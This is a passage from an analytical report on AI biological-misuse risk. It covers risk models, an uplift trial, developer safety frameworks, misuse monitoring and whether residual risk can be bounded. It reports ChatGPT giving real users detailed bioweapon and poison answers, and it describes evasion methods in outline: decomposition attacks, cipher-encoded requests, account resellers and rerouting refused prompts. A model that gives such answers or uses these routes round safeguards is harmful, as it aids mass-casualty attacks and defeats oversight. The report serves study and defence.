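| Able to make the virus: biology PhDs with laboratory training (150,000 people) | 20% | 40% |
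| Able to make the virus: science and engineering graduates (20 million) | 1% | 11% |
| Able to make the virus: others (200 million) | 0.1% | 1% |
| Would try in a given year: biology PhDs | 0.3 per million | 0.3 per million |
| Would try in a given year: graduates | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| Would try in a given year: others | 0.01 per million | 0.02 per million |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
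| Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| **Annual chance of an epidemic** | **0.15%** | **1.0%** |
| **Expected deaths per year** | **2,000** | **14,000** |

Most of the increase comes from the graduates. They make up about a third of the people able and willing to attack without AI, and more than two-thirds with it, before allowing for those who are caught. Righetti values the 12,000 extra expected deaths at about $100 billion a year, the level OpenAI's safety policy uses to define severe harm.

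These figures assume no safeguards. If safeguards stopped 90% of the people who would otherwise benefit from the AI system, whatever their skill, the extra deaths would fall to about 1,200 a year. Righetti's report doesn't make this calculation, and the 90% is the invented figure used earlier. A real estimate would derive that figure from a measured bypass rate.

Righetti's 90% intervals for the annual chance of an epidemic are very wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI system and from 0.15% to 13% with it. The central estimates of expected deaths seem to be medians, the middle values of many simulations. A government that wants to know expected harm needs the average, which is much higher than the median when a few simulations produce enormous losses. If the results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the published ranges imply averages about four times the medians, or nearly 60,000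 deaths a year with the AI system.

Six subject-matter experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% without the AI system to 0.6% with it, and their expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. This is some reassurance that Righetti's estimates are not eccentric, but the reviewers could see those estimates when giving their own, which may have made their answers more similar. Righetti notes that experts on nuclear terrorism have reached very different conclusions with similar models.

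Past events can't settle this either. By the zero-failure formula, even 50 years without an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rule out only annual chances above about 6%, well above both 0.15% and 1.0%.

### A laboratory trial of uplift

Researchers can directly measure one input, the added chance of success, by giving some people AI and others only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

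Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that used safe materials to model the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals, a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial gave a rough measure of how much AI would help a novice who had already bypassed them.

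Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. They also got further through the procedures, and their completion rate was higher on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

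So few people finished that the main comparison had little power to detect an effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.6 times, so AI could have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chance of success. They chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

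The trial provides useful evidence against a very large effect. By a standard calculation from the number of participants who finished the core tasks, the largest plausible increase is about seven percentage points, below the ten-point increase in Righetti's scenario. The comparison is rough. The trial was easier than a real attack because it simplified some tasks, supplied all the equipment and did not require participants to join the tasks into one project, but a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks or ask other people for help.

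A modest effect on each task could matter more in a longer project. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely at each of five independent stages, the chance of completing all five would be more than five times as high. The trial showed no sign of such compounding, since the combined model estimated that AI made completing all three core tasks only 1.3 times as likely.

### What the trial says about newer models

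Participants mostly used models released by mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 arrived six weeks into the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 in its final week. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, even for the models of the time, because better tools and more practised users could get more out of them. For instance, four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model.

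Whether the results apply to later models depends on why the AI group did no better. One explanation is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a task and cannot easily learn from text. If that was the main obstacle, models that merely know more biology would make little difference. Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice, in which case better models should help more.

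The second explanation now has direct support. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reports an analysis, published in November 2026, in which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND examined the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models had often given incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 gave accurate advice more often. For one task, the older model recommended the wrong materials and method, while the newer one got both right. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that participants with AI asked for materials sooner than the others but chose the correct ones no more often.

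*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak), also from SecureBio, argues that inexperience protects less than people assume, because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support, because more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. But very few people in either group completed the whole core sequence, so inexperience was still a serious obstacle to longer work.

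The evidence suggests that the trial's 1.4-fold estimate is probably too low for the models of late 2026, but it doesn't show by how much. More accurate advice doesn't necessarily lead to more completed experiments, and only another trial could measure the difference. In an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the people who ran the 2025 trial proposes running such trials about twice a year. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was under way.

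According to the same account, the result surprised most specialists and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk. It also gave future studies a measured baseline for what novices can do without AI, which experts had disputed. But the trial covered only novices following established procedures. The writer expects trials with teams of experts working on new weapons to be much harder to design, so an important part of the risk has no comparable measurement.

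### How far developers have got

Few developers publish enough for an outsider to make these calculations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On risk modelling, which means setting out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, Meta scored highest at 41%, followed by xAI at 31%. The others scored between 4% and 29%.

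No company published probabilities or severity scores for the risks it had identified. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Clymer and colleagues' safety case could not be made under such a policy, because its central claim is that the risk stays below a stated threshold. Several companies also judged risk relative to their competitors, which could allow standards to fall across the industry.

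The scores cover only what companies promise in their policies, and a company may do more in private or less than it says. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, after the assessment ended. SaferAI, which carried out the assessment, also developed the risk-modelling methods described above, so it was partly scoring companies on whether they use an approach it promotes. But anyone can check whether a policy contains a probability, so that finding doesn't depend on SaferAI's judgment.

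*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* proposes a less demanding way to connect safeguards with risk, which doesn't require estimating the number of attackers or the deaths from an epidemic. Developers would specify how their safeguards must become stronger as a model's biological uplift increases. Evaluators would eventually combine results for the model, its access controls and its monitoring into "safeguard levels", each adequate against certain kinds of attacker. Someone would still have to decide which level each model needs. According to the paper, current evaluations mostly cover the model's own safeguards and leave out other parts of the system.

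Some specialists in safety engineering doubt that the arguments published so far count as safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers usually start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests found no serious problem. They write that in aerospace, an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is only one part of the argument. A full safety case would start before training, with questions such as whether to include dangerous biology in the training data, and continue until the developer retires the system.

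Feakins and colleagues also criticise an earlier AI safety case for attaching evidence to a claim without explaining why the evidence supports it. The misuse case by Clymer and colleagues has the same gap wherever its only support for a claim is the words "expert assessment". It is stronger on the period after release, because it requires continuous testing and commits the developer to act on the results. But it assumes the model has dangerous knowledge and covers only how to guard it, so it leaves out decisions that might have made the safeguards less important.

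## What watching real use can and cannot show

Safeguard tests depend on testers guessing what attackers will do. After release, a developer can look at what people actually try, which has uncovered dangerous answers and suspicious research that earlier safeguards let through. But monitoring can't show how much misuse escaped notice, and estimating residual risk requires that number.

### From a flag to a fix

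Most monitoring starts with software. A classifier that blocks a request can also alert the developer's staff, and other programs search stored conversations. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, which describes how the company investigates misuse, also lists leads from its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators then read the conversations to work out what the user was doing, and look for linked accounts, such as those that log in through the same servers as a banned account.

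If the case is serious, the developer bans the accounts, may warn other companies or the authorities, and uses the conversations to improve its safeguards. For example, Anthropic investigated people who had used Claude to write software for rockets and armed drones, and has since launched new classifiers for explosives and weapons development. Such cases are valuable because they involve real attackers, but they include only the methods that monitoring detected.

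### The Wall Street Journal investigation

On July 25, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons since the summer of 2025, and that some had received detailed answers. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). Experts on biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". They also thought some could be used in mass-casualty attacks, according to *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (CybersecAsia, 2026). OpenAI's staff said a high school biology student could follow the instructions.

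OpenAI banned the accounts but didn't notify the authorities, and no federal law required it to. The company told the Journal that it refers such conversations to law enforcement when it considers the danger credible. It also said that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests and can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days.

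The investigation is strong evidence that the safeguards failed with real users, but weaker evidence of how much danger resulted, because "hundreds" is the number of people who asked, not the number who got a usable answer or meant to act on it. Pearl also suspects that reliable books are still more dangerous than chatbots.

Monitoring also helps only if the developer acts on it. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI's staff kept finding problematic answers after the release of GPT-5, but the company lowered the model's internal risk rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. OpenAI may have had other evidence for the lower rating. Still, a developer that finds failures in its logs has to decide how many refusals it will accept to prevent them.

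### Five biology cases at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on September 10, covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases of research that could have supported the development of biological weapons.

| Subject of the research | How the researcher used Claude | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
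| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity | To write a grant application | The biology classifier blocked the requests |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | To plan experiments and analyse data over several weeks | Classifiers confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | To draft an entire grant application in about an hour | The classifier allowed it, since the work focused on weakening a virus |
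| Toxins from venomous animals | To build a catalogue and software for optimising the toxins | The classifier let most of it through by design |
| Redesigned toxins | To design them and write progress reports | The classifier let most of it through by design |

The chikungunya investigation began with a blocked request. Reviewers noticed that a military institute would carry out the research, although the application presented it as civilian. They looked further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. In the orthopoxvirus case, login records connected the account to a group of banned accounts, and the account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for using Claude from unsupported regions.

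None of this established that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and doesn't assert that they meant harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." The same experiments could help develop vaccines or medicines. One researcher told Claude to keep the identities of the toxins vague in progress reports, which is suspicious. Hiding a location is less suspicious, because anyone in an unsupported region has to do it to use Claude.

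Reading more of the conversations might not reveal the purpose either, because the user may not know it. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

Two biosecurity experts who reviewed the report before publication were more alarmed. Andrew Weber told The New York Times that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said they were real-world evidence for the concern that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*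 (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks.

Weber's description goes further than the published evidence. Anthropic concludes only that researchers linked to states of concern routinely evade its access controls to do work with both peaceful and military uses. It doesn't consider the cases evidence of an imminent threat. When it examined 30 days of activity associated with those states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

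### Why detected cases are a minimum

The total number of cases is roughly the number detected divided by the detection rate. Anthropic detected five, so there were about 10 in all if it catches half of them, and about 100 if it catches one in twenty. The detection rate is unknown, so the five cases set a minimum but no maximum. Finding no cases would also be weak evidence that there were none, because at a detection rate of one in twenty, ten separate cases would all go undetected about 60% of the time.

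The minimum applies only to suspicious research. If all five researchers had peaceful aims, no weapons projects were detected. The detected cases may also be unrepresentative, because careless people are easier to catch. Anthropic notes that users who openly state a malicious purpose are often not very sophisticated.

Some activity leaves nothing to detect. The chikungunya platform used a service with zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't store conversations. Its operator was back within days of Anthropic's ban, and the platform's developer later changed the software so that prompts Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models. An AI developer that sees fewer attempts after a fix therefore can't assume that fewer people are trying, since some may have moved to models it can't observe, such as private copies of open-weight models, which nobody monitors.

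Developers can also create blind spots by accident. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers didn't run on conversations with the contractors who help train and test its models. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging of flagged requests, so reviewers had nothing to review. Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the outside firms that hired the contractors.

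Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos models. That is somewhat encouraging, but Fable 5 had been on general release for only about two months of the period the report covers.

### Harm spread over many requests

Monitoring is hardest when every request looks harmless. Before a man set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, he asked ChatGPT questions including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites this case as a reason to test whether developers can detect misuse split across many requests.

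The researchers needed questions that a well-guarded model would refuse and a weaker, unguarded one couldn't answer, since otherwise an attacker would have no reason to use the guarded model. They had an AI model rewrite questions from an existing test of hazardous knowledge to make them more dangerous, then kept those that several capable models answered identically, Claude refused, and weaker models usually got wrong. Out of 4,800 candidates, 50 biology questions remained, along with some on cybersecurity.

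In a decomposition attack, a weak model splits a forbidden question into harmless-looking ones, asks a strong model each of them, and combines the answers. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly. The best of four conventional jailbreaks raised this to 18.7%, and the best decomposition attack to 50.6%. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused much less, conventional jailbreaks did slightly better than decomposition. Attackers may therefore have more reason to split up their requests as developers get better at blocking jailbreaks.

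The researchers then measured how often a detector gave a harmful prompt a higher suspicion score than a harmless one. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time. The classifier Llama Guard 3 achieved 71% on jailbreaks but only 60% on decomposed requests. Training it on examples of the attacks raised these figures to 89% and 76%.

The defence worked better when it judged users instead of single prompts. It stored up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and asked a model to judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the score rose from 71% to 86%. Attackers could still cause many more false alarms by mixing in harmless requests, but the test was demanding because the harmless prompts came from questions on similar subjects.

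The defence assumes that the developer can link all of one person's requests. A person can break that link by using several accounts, and a reseller mixes many customers' requests in one account. In the orthopoxvirus case, the grant application was a small part of tens of thousands of messages.

Anthropic's later investigations found the same weakness in deployed safeguards. One Iranian user building surveillance software divided the work into ordinary web-development tasks. Claude refused nine out of ten of the user's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work across later sessions. Anthropic eventually found this user and several weapons developers who had also divided their work. These cases show that investigators can reconstruct a project from its pieces, but not how often they fail to do so.

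### Estimating the detection rate

The most direct method is to plant test cases. A trusted team opens ordinary accounts, acts like people planning an attack, and records how many of its projects the monitors catch. The reviewers mustn't know which accounts are tests. If the monitors caught 10 of 20 planted projects, the estimated detection rate would be 50%, with a 95% range of about 27% to 73%. If they had also detected five real cases, that range would imply about 7 to 18 real cases in all. Allowing for chance in the number of real detections would widen this range.

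The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the testers imitate real attackers. If they ask openly for a weapon, they measure how well the developer catches careless attackers. To measure how well it catches patient ones, the testers would have to spend weeks splitting up their requests, changing accounts and buying access through resellers, and report a separate detection rate for each approach.

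Developers can also estimate how many cases of misuse they miss by comparing two independent ways of finding them. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly, by marking and releasing one group of animals and then checking how many of a second catch are marked. Suppose automated flags find 20 cases, outside reports find ten, and four are on both lists. The flags found four of the ten cases reported from outside, which suggests that they detect 40% of all cases and that there are about 50 in total. The two methods found 26 different cases, so about 24 remain undetected. If both methods mostly catch careless people, the lists will overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate will be too low.

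A third possibility is to search old logs with better tools. After discovering the gap in its contractor monitoring, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine everything the contractors had written. According to Constantin, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and red teaming accounted for all but 62 of the rest. The search could have missed cases too, which Anthropic could check by counting how many known red-team exercises the model had flagged.

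Reading conversations at random is much less useful. If reviewers read 10,000 of the contractors' 133 million exchanges and found no misuse, the true rate could still be as high as three in 10,000 by the rule of three, or about 40,000 harmful exchanges.

### The privacy cost of keeping logs

All these methods except planted tests require stored conversations. Planted tests measure monitoring, which usually relies on stored conversations too. Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biology requires data retention, along with checks on who users are and where they work. Its cases support this, since investigators judged the chikungunya research partly by the institution involved and could follow the bird flu project only by reading weeks of messages. But Anthropic selected the cases and has a commercial interest in keeping out unauthorised users.

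Most people whose conversations investigators read will be innocent. Suppose ten of a model's million users are planning an attack, and monitoring flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag nine attackers and about 1,000 other people. Some of those 1,000 will be scientists with unpublished work, and others may have asked about a poison because they were afraid they had swallowed it.

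Logs can also expose the private information of people who never chose to use the service. Anthropic found that Chinese AI companies had passed their own users' conversations to Claude, including names, email addresses and company data. Anthropic was right to investigate, but its staff or software had to examine those users' private information to do so.

Keeping only flagged conversations would protect more people's privacy, but would prevent developers from finding what their classifiers had missed. The search of the contractors' transcripts worked because Anthropic still had eleven months of them. The 30-day retention period for Fable 5 is a compromise. Developers could search the last month's conversations with a better classifier, but could miss the beginning of a project that takes most of a year. Longer retention is easiest to justify for advanced biology, where slow projects could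 do the most harm and a developer can limit access to researchers who agree to longer retention. For most other uses, the extra evidence is unlikely to justify keeping everyone's conversations for longer.

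## Whether the remaining risk can be bounded

A government deciding whether to let a repaired model back on the market would like an upper bound on its residual risk, meaning a figure that the risk does not exceed, given stated assumptions and a stated level of confidence. Some critics doubt that anyone can supply one. The case against a bound has six premises:

1. Attackers adapt, so no set of test attacks is a sample of future attacks.
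2. Layers of defence may fail together, so nobody can simply multiply their failure rates.
3. Catastrophic attacks have been too rare to show how often they happen, and expert estimates differ widely.
4. A few enormous disasters account for most of the expected harm, so the average depends on events nobody has observed.
5. Tools, rival models and known capabilities change after the assessment.
6. The developer produces most of the evidence and withholds part of it.

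There is good evidence for each premise. There is also a reply to each, which usually involves bounding something easier than total expected harm.

### Attackers who adapt

Developers accept that attackers will keep finding ways around safeguards. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make a model fully jailbreak-proof. Park (2026), in *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No*, summarises a Wired report that White House officials demanded full protection against jailbreaks before they would approve Fable's release, and that security experts called the demand technically impossible. The government lifted its export controls on Fable 5 five days after Park's article, without such a guarantee.

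A low failure rate on past attacks may not last, because attackers change their methods when a developer blocks them. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacks that adapted to the model's answers succeeded against Fable 5 more than a hundred times as often as attacks that used a fixed disguise.

However, inventing a new technique takes time and money, so a developer can try to bound the cost of an attack instead of its success rate. This doesn't require predicting which techniques attackers will use. The cost can vary by model. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI reports that it broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

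The figures for the two weaker models are more certain. By breaking Grok 4.5, FAR.AI proved that a skilled attacker can break it for $300 or less. Its failure to break Fable 5 doesn't prove that the cost is at least $14,000, because another team might find a cheaper way. A safety claim needs a minimum cost, which is harder to establish than a maximum. If ten comparable teams each spent $14,000 and failed, up to 26% of such teams could still succeed, according to the zero-failure formula. To bring that limit below 5%, 59 teams would all have to fail. For comparison, four private organisations tested GPT-5.6 before its release.

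The cost of a jailbreak also has to be more than the relevant attackers can afford. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues covers novices with up to $30,000, some of whom could pay $14,000 for a jailbreak. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, everyone else can use it for free.

Attackers can also choose between companies. If several models offer the same dangerous help, the lowest cost of attacking any of them is what matters, and in FAR.AI's test that was under $300. FAR.AI has proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards based on defences that other developers already use. Raising the weakest model to that standard could hinder attackers more than further work on Fable 5 would.

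### Layers that fail together

Anthropic says that none of Fable 5's safety mechanisms is enough alone, but that together they make the model "very difficult to misuse". Quantifying that difficulty requires knowing how often the mechanisms fail on the same requests.

Suppose a developer tests two filters on 10,000 attacks, and each blocks 99% of them and misses 100. If the misses are unrelated, the second filter catches 99 of the 100 that got past the first, so only one attack in 10,000 gets through both.

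Now suppose that 90 of the 10,000 attacks use a cipher that neither filter can decode. Each filter misses those 90 and ten others, so each still blocks 99%. At least 90 attacks get through both filters, but a developer who multiplied the two failure rates would have expected one.

In general, if each filter misses a share m of attacks, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that gets through both is:

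m² + ρm(1 − m)

For two 99% filters, this gives:

| Correlation between misses | Attacks that get through both, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | about 50 |
| 1 | 100 |

Even a weak correlation between the two filters' failures can greatly raise the rate at which both fail. Some correlation is likely when both filters are AI systems that learned from similar examples, and AISI got requests past Anthropic's classifiers with ciphers. Attackers also search for disguises that work on both filters and keep using the ones they find, so the combined failure rate in real use can be far higher than in any test.

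However strongly their failures are correlated, two filters in a row cannot let through more attacks than the better one would alone, provided that adding one doesn't weaken the other. The developer in the example can therefore still claim that at most 1% of the tested attacks get through.

A developer can get a tighter figure by testing the second filter on 100 attacks that the first one missed. If the second filter blocks them all, the zero-failure formula shows that it misses at most about 3% of such attacks. Since the first filter misses only 1% of attacks, the two together miss at most about 0.03%. This is three times the 0.01% found by multiplying the filters' separate miss rates, but it doesn't assume that their misses are unrelated. Collecting 100 misses takes about 10,000 attacks, and the result applies only to attacks like those in the test.

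Developers can also make failures less correlated by choosing layers that rely on different information. An identity check doesn't depend on the prompt, so a cipher that defeats a filter has no effect on the check. A patient attacker could still defeat both, but would have to use a cipher and also buy access from a reseller.

### Too few disasters to count

Even a perfect measurement of the safeguards would not show how many attackers there are or how likely they are to succeed. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026), who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that there is no mature science of AI risk assessment and that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Westover therefore expects safety cases to depend on "unprincipled judgements".

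The historical record is too short to replace those judgements. By the rule of three, it would take about 2,000 years without an epidemic caused by a lone attacker to show that the annual chance of one is at most 0.15%, Righetti's estimate for a world without advanced AI. Expert estimates are available sooner, but Righetti's range for a world with advanced AI was 0.15% to 13%, a nearly 90-fold difference.

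A wide range of estimates can still be enough to make some decisions. If a government requires safeguards whenever the annual chance of an epidemic is above 0.1%, every figure in Righetti's range leads to the same answer. If the limit is 1%, the range includes figures on both sides of it, and the government has to decide how cautious to be.

A cautious estimate might use the worst plausible value for every input. Suppose the risk estimate is the product of four inputs, each of which could be ten times higher than its best estimate. Using the worst value for all four multiplies the risk estimate by 10,000. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an equally cautious total is only 100 times the best estimate, because all four inputs are unlikely to be at their worst together. But the errors may be related. An expert who underestimates how many people want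 to carry out an attack may also underestimate how capable they are. Choosing between 100 and 10,000 therefore requires a further judgement about how closely the errors are related, and that choice can determine whether a company may release its model.

### When the largest attacks dominate

Even if the number of attacks is known, the average number of deaths per attack is hard to estimate. Suppose that of 1,000 possible attacks, 999 would each kill ten people and one would kill a million. The average is about 1,010 deaths. Someone who studied 300 of these attacks at random would have a 70% chance of missing the largest, and would then estimate the average at ten.

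Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed. The effect is milder in Righetti's estimates, where the average is about four times the median. A heavier tail could make that ratio much larger.

Instead of estimating the average, a developer can bound the chance that losses exceed a stated amount. This doesn't require estimating how bad the worst case could be. In the example, the chance that an attack kills more than 1,000 people is one in 1,000 whether the largest attack would kill one million people or 100 million.

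A weakness of limiting only the probability that a model causes more than 1,000 deaths is that two models could have the same probability, although one could contribute to a far worse disaster. A regulator can reduce this problem by setting several limits, for example at 1,000, 100,000 and ten million deaths, and allowing a much smaller probability at each higher number. Someone still has to choose the numbers of deaths and the probabilities, and there is least evidence about the largest disasters.

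### Assessments that go out of date

A bound that is good on the day of release may not stay good, because attackers might later find better tools or discover that the model can do something the tests missed. In a laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found little benefit from mid-2025 models, but newer models give accurate advice more often.

Stronger open-weight models increase the total danger, but they reduce how much of it a company can prevent by safeguarding its own hosted model, because attackers can use the open-weight models instead. An assessment made before those models were released may therefore underestimate the danger to the public and overestimate the share that one developer can control.

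Specialists in other industries expect assessments to change. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to cover a system's whole life, and say that continuing to evaluate it after release is among the most basic principles of safety engineering.

Assessors can allow for change by giving each estimate an expiry date. Suppose an assessment puts the risk at a quarter of the permitted level, and experts think it could double every six months. The risk could reach the limit after a year, so the estimate should expire by then. If the risk could double every three months, the estimate should expire within six months. Certain events should end an estimate early, such as the publication of a universal jailbreak or the release of a much stronger open-weight model.

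Fast repair limits how long the system stays vulnerable. If universal jailbreaks appear four times a year and the developer takes two weeks to notice and block each one, attackers have a working jailbreak for eight weeks a year, or 15% of the time. Cutting the delay to two days reduces this to about 2%. Since Anthropic can train a new classifier in less than an hour, most of the reduction would have to come from noticing jailbreaks sooner and deploying the fix faster.

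These figures cover only jailbreaks that the developer notices. An attacker who keeps a technique secret may use it for months, and the developer can't repair a downloaded copy of the model. Westover objects more generally to plans that wait for danger to appear, comparing them to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find the brakes weaker than expected.

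### Evidence that the developer controls

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has acknowledged that the public evidence is selective. In September 2026 he published an essay calling for slower AI development. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes his admission that although Anthropic's safety documents run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball, who grades companies on their documentation, points out that a long document can still be incomplete.

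The Fable 5 case supports this, since Anthropic left out the number of attempts behind its 99% figure and gave no block rate for its loosened biology classifier. Publishing the number of attempts would not help anyone build a weapon. Developers do have good reason to withhold some other evidence, such as a full account of a successful jailbreak, because it would help attackers.

Employees also see evidence that outsiders don't. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who think the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. Their opinions don't measure the risk of misuse, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. Still, outsiders can't check these concerns without access to the models.

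The obvious remedy is to give outside evaluators access. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. They can look for evidence that the company didn't think to publish or chose to withhold.

Access doesn't give evaluators the power to act on what they find. Amodei compared METR's monitoring of Anthropic to bank regulation. Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. In his full article, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race while calling for it to slow down. Westover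 similarly worries that if the methods for judging safety are weak and the pressure to continue is strong, outside auditors may approve dangerous models and leave the public worse informed than before.

Amodei now proposes laws that would require government agencies or licensed third parties to test the most advanced models, and would let the government block a release. Lifland (2026), who also writes for the AI Futures Project, supports both in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, though he disagrees with much of the rest of Amodei's plan. He thinks disputes over individual models will be unavoidable while risk assessment is so undeveloped, but he would rather have the government decide whether to allow a release than leave that decision to the companies.

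### Three possible conclusions

People who say that the risk can't be bounded may mean that no bound exists, that no useful bound exists, or that any bound depends on judgement. The six premises support these claims to very different degrees.

The remaining risk can be bounded. Two filters that each block 99% of a set of attacks together let through at most 1% of that set. A crude limit is always available, even for catastrophic harm. If the annual chance of any attack is at most one in 1,000, the expected number of deaths can't exceed a thousandth of the world's population, or about eight million a year. That bound is valid but too loose for any regulator to use.

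Whether the remaining risk can be bounded tightly enough to affect a decision depends on the model and the attack. A bound this tight is most likely when the developer hosts the model, the attacker has little money, and the attack needs many answers from the model over several weeks. The developer can then measure the cost of getting past the safeguards, and has time to notice a jailbreak and fix the system. Clymer and colleagues designed their safety case for roughly these conditions.

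The remaining risk is much harder to bound for open-weight models, for attacks that need only one or two answers, and when the attacker is a government with a large budget. Once people can remove a model's safeguards, the developer has to show that the model couldn't help much with misuse even without them.

The upper estimate of biological risk is too high to be a useful bound. The top of Righetti's range, a 13% annual chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, amounts to 325,000 expected deaths a year. If safeguards stopped nine in ten attackers, the figure would still be about 32,500, well above the roughly 12,000 deaths that would count as severe harm under OpenAI's safety policy. With these estimates and a 90% effective safeguard, no one could be 95% sure of staying below that level. Safeguards that stopped 97% of attackers would bring the figure below 12,000, but nobody has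 shown that any system does that against attackers who adapt.

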